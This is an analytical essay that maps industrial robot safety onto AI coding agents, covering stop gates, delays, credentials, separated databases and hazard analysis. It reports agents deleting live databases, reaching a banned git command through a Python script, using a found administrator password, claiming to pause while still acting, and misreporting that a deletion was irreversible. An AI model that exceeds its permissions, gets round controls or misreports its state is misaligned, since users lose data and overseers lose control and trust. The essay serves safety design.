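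Some designs avoid the problem. OpenAI's framework does not allow a time limit on a tool that it cannot interrupt, much as a robot will not run with its gate open. Khan also built SoundGate, a separate program that every action with outside effects has to pass through. It holds an action until someone decides, and blocks it if the person has rejected it or cancelled the run. If the agent can't reach SoundGate, the action does not happen. In Khan's own tests, SoundGate prevented every violation on all six frameworks and added about a millisecond per write.

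SoundGate works only if every action goes through it. The interlock on Wanda Holbrook's welding line similarly relied on people entering through the gate, and it could not detect someone stepping over a lowered door.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for generating safety tests, includes a case that no robot could produce, in which the agent acknowledges the pause in words but keeps using its tools. A written acknowledgement is therefore poor evidence that an agent has stopped.

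A stop can also arrive too late. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. In one scenario, the command to shut the agent down comes after the harm because the warning was delayed or the company's procedure took too long. The documents include a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so a monitor with that delay would have raised the alarm long after the database was gone.

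Robot designers handle this with the separation distance, which gives the arm time to stop before anyone reaches it. For agents, a delay before an irreversible command takes effect serves the same purpose. The delay must be longer than the time needed to notice the problem, decide what to do and deliver the stop. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions leaves ample time even with a 30-minute monitor.

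### Repairs that trigger an action

When a worker clears a jam, the repair can supply the signal the machine was waiting for and so start it. The deletion at DataTalks.Club was only partly similar. The old state file that Alexey Grigorev supplied made a deletion command apply to the live platform, but the agent still had to propose the command and Grigorev had to approve it.

Khan's tests contain a closer match. When a person approves a paused step in LangGraph, the framework reruns that step from the beginning. If the step took a payment before asking for approval, the customer pays twice. The approval triggers an action that nobody requested, and public incident reports describe failures of this kind. LangGraph's documentation mentions the rerun, so a coder classifying the failure would record a specification gap with the note "accepted limit".

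In a robot cell, it helps to require a deliberate restart from outside, so that clearing the fault does not by itself restart the robot. This remedy does not carry over to software agents. In LangGraph, the restart is already deliberate, and the restart itself causes the damage. A record of completed work helps instead, and three of the frameworks keep one.

### Fences and permissions

Zone boundaries fail when people treat two areas as separate although the same controls reach both. Software agents have clearly failed in the same way in several cases. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment with a token that also reached live data. According to Wang and colleagues, Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's cache when it deleted a user's entire drive partition. At Amazon, Kiro inherited an engineer's place in the approval process as well as the engineer's permissions,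 so a rule that required two people no longer worked as intended.

Kumar and colleagues treat such failures as failures of a whole system, in which the model's behaviour combines with its credentials, its tools and the authority people have given it. This fits the robot accidents well, because neither the arm nor the person in the next cell is dangerous alone.

A permission limit keeps a software agent away from things that matter to people. This makes it closer to the bolts that hold a robot to the floor than to a fence, which keeps people away from the machine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends restrictions of this kind, called sandboxing, which limit how an agent can directly affect the world.

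An integrator can measure how far a robot arm reaches, but an agent's reach depends on what all its credentials allow, including any it finds while working. An agent may also get around a ban. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) mentions reports of agents that were forbidden to use the git command and reached the same functions through a Python script. A robot arm does not search for gaps in its fence, so a fence with one small gap may protect people for years, but a list of forbidden commands with one gap may fail the first time an agent finds the listed commands blocked.

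Limits should therefore cover what an agent can affect, not particular ways of affecting it, and should not depend on the agent's cooperation. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking every tool call outside the agent before it runs. Its example is a calendar agent that moves a meeting because of a medical appointment and emails colleagues the reason. The paper uses STPA to derive a requirement that such emails must not reveal private details, then turns it into a rule about which data may flow into which tool. Some flows are always blocked, some are always allowed, and others need the user's confirmation.

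Doshi and colleagues checked the idea in Alloy, a program that searches a simplified model for sequences of steps that break a rule. Without the policy, the search quickly found private data leaking into an outgoing email. With the policy, it found no violation within its limits, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. This shows that the rules are consistent, but they had not yet been tested on a working agent. The labels also have to be right, because if the calendar marks the appointment as public, the rule will allow it into the email.

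### Lockout and revoked credentials

Lockout/tagout prevents a robot from moving, whatever its program does next. Revoking an agent's credentials works the same way, so it is a better counterpart than a typed prohibition, which the agent can weigh against its other instructions.

However, revocation is easier to get wrong, because a robot cell has a known set of energy supplies, while an agent may have access to credentials that nobody remembers. In the database experiments by Kaya and colleagues, some agents with restricted permissions used an administrator password they had come across. Revoking only these agents' official accounts would not have stopped them.

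The effects of access can also continue after the access ends. Wang and colleagues report that Microsoft Copilot kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private. Similarly, a machine without power may still hold compressed air or a raised load, which maintenance workers have to release before they can work safely. The equivalent for an agent is clearing stored copies and queued work as well as closing the account.

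The other difference is that under lockout, the person at risk applies the lock and keeps the key, whereas an agent's credentials usually belong to an administrator, who may not be one of the people whose files are at risk. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' published safety frameworks include a role with the authority to expand an agent's deployment but none with the authority to reduce it. The companies may have someone with that authority internally, but somebody has to know who can revoke an agent's access if it starts deleting files at night.

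Carlucci and colleagues also warn that exceptions to permission rules accumulate, each reasonable when granted. Something similar happened at Ajin, where supervisors and workers got used to entering cells without lockout. Giving each agent its own account, with credentials that expire after the task, would make it easier to revoke access and review exceptions.

### Production mistaken for staging

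When a robot handles a person as a workpiece, its sensor detects that something is there but not what it is. Similarly, a deletion command works equally well on test data and live data. Agents in Kaya and colleagues' trials emptied a live database instead of the test area, and the PocketOS agent may have made the same mistake. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests are a better-documented case, because the models attacked real systems that the testers had told them were simulated.

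For agents, a separate database with separate credentials is a good counterpart to the grate around the meat-packing platform. In Wang, Alam and colleagues' recreation of the Replit incident, no agent wiped live records when the tests used a separate database.

A simple light beam can't distinguish a foot from a box, so the fault at the plant lay in the specification. But an agent can often look up which database it is connected to, and in many of the rebuilt incidents it had already read something that revealed the hazard. If it had that information and still got the database wrong, that is a sensing failure. The same deletion can therefore involve a specification gap in the platform and a sensing failure in the agent, and separating the databases protects against both.

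### A blind scanner and a stale view

A safety scanner measures its field many times a second. An agent may read a file once and rely on it for the rest of the task, while colleagues go on editing. Suppose people change a record at random, λ times an hour on average, and the agent acts t hours after reading it. The chance that its information is out of date is:

p = 1 − e^(−λt)

With two changes an hour and a ten-minute gap, p is about 28%. If the agent rereads the record one second before acting, p falls to about 0.06%. The real risk could be higher, because people do not edit at random and may well be busiest with the files the agent is working on.

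A database can completely close the gap between when an agent reads a record and when it changes it, by accepting the change only if nobody has altered the record in the meantime. By contrast, no robot cell can guarantee that a person won't step forward between the scan and the movement.

This protects against changes but not against misreading. The DataTalks.Club agent had the correct state file but apparently treated it as a list of duplicates. For robots, the remedy for poor detection is a scanner with a rating, such as the smallest leg it will reliably detect, and a calculation that uses the rating. Nobody can look up a comparable rating for how reliably an agent understands a file, so the same kind of calculation isn't possible. Sensing failures therefore have the same structure in robots and agents, but only part of the protection carries over.

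| Mechanism in robot accidents | Agent counterpart | Safeguard for agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person takes a waiting robot for one that is off | An action goes ahead while a run is paused | A gate outside the framework | Partial: shown in tests, with no documented incident |
| A stop fails to reach the machine | Cancelled work still takes effect | The same gate, and a delay before irreversible commands | Carries over, but a stop may leave work half done |
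| A repair triggers the restart | Resuming a run repeats a finished action | A record of completed work | The warning carries over, the remedy does not |
| A machine crosses a zone boundary | A credential reaches beyond the task | Limits enforced outside the agent | Carries over, but agents may find other routes |
| A machine handles a person as a workpiece | An agent treats live data as test data | Separate databases and credentials | Carries over |
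| A scanner misses a person | An agent acts on outdated or misread information | A check at the moment of writing | Partial: misreading remains |

### Speed, half-finished work and recovery

Some differences between robots and agents affect every row of the table. A robot can hurt only people within its reach, and its speed is limited, but an agent's error can spread much further. Wang and colleagues describe an access check that let in the people it should have blocked. The app builder Lovable's agent wrote the check, which ended up in more than 170 applications, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

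Halting a robot is usually safe, though a humanoid may fall over and an arm may keep someone pinned. Halting an agent can cause damage. If an agent moving customer records is stopped after deleting the originals but before writing the copies, the records are lost. Khan's gate does not solve this, because it does not undo the earlier steps of a job that stops partway. Developers can reduce the risk by having the agent write and check the copies before deleting the originals, or by grouping the steps into a transaction that the database completes or cancels as a whole.

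Mistakes by software agents are easier to recover from than those by robots. A crushed hand can't be undone, so almost every robot safeguard has to work before contact. The databases at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS were all restored. A backup in a separate account lets people recover data even after every other safeguard has failed, which may justify accepting a specification gap that would be intolerable in a robot cell.

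This advantage has limits. Most of the partition that Antigravity deleted could not be recovered because the command had bypassed the recycle bin. Another agent in Wang and colleagues' collection removed a person from a waiting list while testing what a booking system allowed, and could not restore their place. A backup also can't recall an email or make leaked data private again. Safeguards should therefore be judged by whether someone can reverse the particular action, even when the system as a whole has backups.

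The advantage disappears when an agent controls a machine. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) studies coding agents that write and run programs for a robot arm. The agents receive camera images and text from files, emails, web pages and the robot's own software, so an outdated file could lead to a physical movement. The paper counts an attempt as unsafe if it reaches a harmful state at any step, even if the agent then finishes the job. The safeguards for robots apply directly to such systems, in addition to those for agents.

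Causes are also easier to establish for agents than for robots. Investigators of a robot death can rerun the robot's program, but not the person's decisions. For agents, Du and Chen describe a method that reruns an incident with one command removed, to check whether the harm would still have happened. The rerun is exact if the model and its surroundings can be reproduced, but if a company hosts the model and may change it, the rerun gives only a probability that the harm would still have happened.

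### The case for system safety

People disagree about whether to apply methods from machinery and aviation to AI. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and managers, and not of any single component. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. One is that highly reliable software can be unsafe, because it may reliably do the wrong thing. Another is that operators' errors result from the environment they work in, so designers should change it.

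Dobbe also sets out four conditions for controlling a process safely. The controller needs a goal that includes safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. An agent that can delete a database table but can't see who depends on it meets the second condition but not the third. A developer could easily check for this before giving an agent access.

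Leveson, quoted by Dobbe, attributes nearly all serious accidents involving software over a twenty-year period to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. This may also be true of the databases and permission systems around an agent, but specification gaps may not cause most failures of the agent itself. Conventional software executes its code as written, whereas an agent may break a clear instruction. That was the most common type of failure in the GitHub issues that Al Hasan and Biswas studied.

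In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. Dobbe argues that safety requirements only make sense for a particular use, so nobody can show that a model is safe for every use at once. Dobbe recommends simpler systems that engineers can analyse for many safety-critical tasks.

### Fixed functions and trained operators

The main objection is that these methods were made for machines with fixed functions and trained operators. Wang and colleagues note that research on supervising automation studied such operators, not ordinary users who delegate open-ended tasks in everyday language. Winfield and colleagues similarly contrast industrial robots, whose operators take courses and follow strict protocols, with social robots for untrained users. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that a traditional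 safety argument assumes that the same input gives the same output, and that the argument stays valid until the next design change. However, a company can update an AI model without telling its users.

Robot safety never had the dependable trained operators that the objection assumes. The die-casting operator who died in 1984 had completed the manufacturer's course three weeks earlier, and OSHA found that Ajin had never taught its workers how to use locks. Dobbe (2022) discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The driver was supposed to watch the road but was looking at her phone, and investigators also blamed Uber for doing too little about complacency. Many of the best robot safety measures exist because people don't follow procedures.

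The part about fixed functions is more serious. An integrator can list every task people will perform in a robot cell, even changing a lamp, but nobody can list every task users will give a general-purpose agent. Doshi and colleagues concede this and restrict their method to single-purpose agents. Dobbe (2022) also writes that it would be naive to expect the methods to apply straightforwardly to AI.

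STPA offers a partial way around the problem because it starts from the losses people want to avoid and the commands a controller can give, rather than from a list of tasks. A user may ask an agent for anything, but on a given day the agent has access to particular accounts and databases, and an analyst can ask what would happen if it deleted, published or overwrote each of them. This works only as long as somebody keeps a current list of what the agent can access.

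### What happened when people tried it

Carlucci and colleagues applied three system safety methods to their imagined company. STPA and a related method for early designs needed little adaptation. The third, FRAM, is used to study how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. The researchers had to override its assumption that technical components vary little, because this is false for AI agents.

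A FRAM analysis identified two problems. A human reviewer usually reads the agent's explanation together with its code, and may then check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Replacing the model with a newer one can also leave monitors calibrated to the old one, much as fitting a robot with a new gripper calls for a new risk assessment. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool for safety analysis and found a related hazard, which is that two documents could come from different model versions without anyone noticing.

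These studies show that the methods can generate plausible hazards, but not that the hazards occur or that finding them prevents harm. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and acknowledge that other analysts might have produced a different list. The best evidence of a benefit comes from conventional software. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Google judged that an analysis done at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. It made that judgement in hindsight, and the service was not an AI agent.

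Copying the form of a machinery standard is harder. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes that each layer of an agent system should state what it assumes and what it guarantees, with a safe stop if a guarantee fails. This resembles Jackson's separation of assumptions from specifications. But the paper's example uses physical limits, a maximum speed and a maximum force. An agent's limits might be a maximum number of deleted records or a maximum payment, and these can't be derived from pain thresholds as a robot's force limits can. The number of deleted records may also be a poor measure of harm, since deleting one important record could be worse than deleting a thousand others.

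The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) takes the middle position that safety engineering is particularly relevant, but that extending it to general-purpose AI needs further work. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) makes a different objection, that defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering would exclude other worthwhile projects. Even if correct, this objection doesn't count against using hazard analysis for agents that share databases with people. The methods are already useful there for finding missing safeguards. They can't yet support a claim that a general-purpose agent is safe, because that would require a complete list of its uses, which nobody has.

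### Verdict for each class

Specification gaps carry over to software agents. Confidence is high for gaps in the services around an agent, but only moderate for gaps in its instructions, because public records rarely include those instructions. Railway's deletion rule and Replit's shared database have the same structure as a robot cell that restarts whenever its light beam is unbroken. Separating databases and delaying deletions address the cause, and a reconstruction of the Replit incident with a matched control supports this.

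We have moderate confidence that mistaken expectations also carry over. Grigorev and Crane, the founder of PocketOS, both described false beliefs about what a command or a token would do. The remedies are less certain to carry over. A robot's status lamp takes its signal from the controller, but an agent's account of its own state is generated text and can be wrong. Jason Lemkin found this when Replit's agent told him that the deletion was irreversible. Users need a status display based on the system's records rather than the agent's description.

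We have moderate confidence that sensing failures carry over to software agents, but low confidence that the robot safeguards against them do. Agents do act on outdated or misread information, but in most documented incidents we can't tell whether the agent misread the situation or understood it and acted anyway. Checks made at the moment an agent writes a change solve the part of the problem caused by other people's edits.

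The robot scheme fits worst when an agent understands a clear instruction and breaks it. The coding rule classes this as an "other fault", along with a worn brake. An engineer can measure a brake's stopping time and replace the brake before it becomes dangerous, but there is no such routine for an agent's obedience. Limits that don't depend on the agent, such as withheld credentials, protect against these faults whatever their cause.
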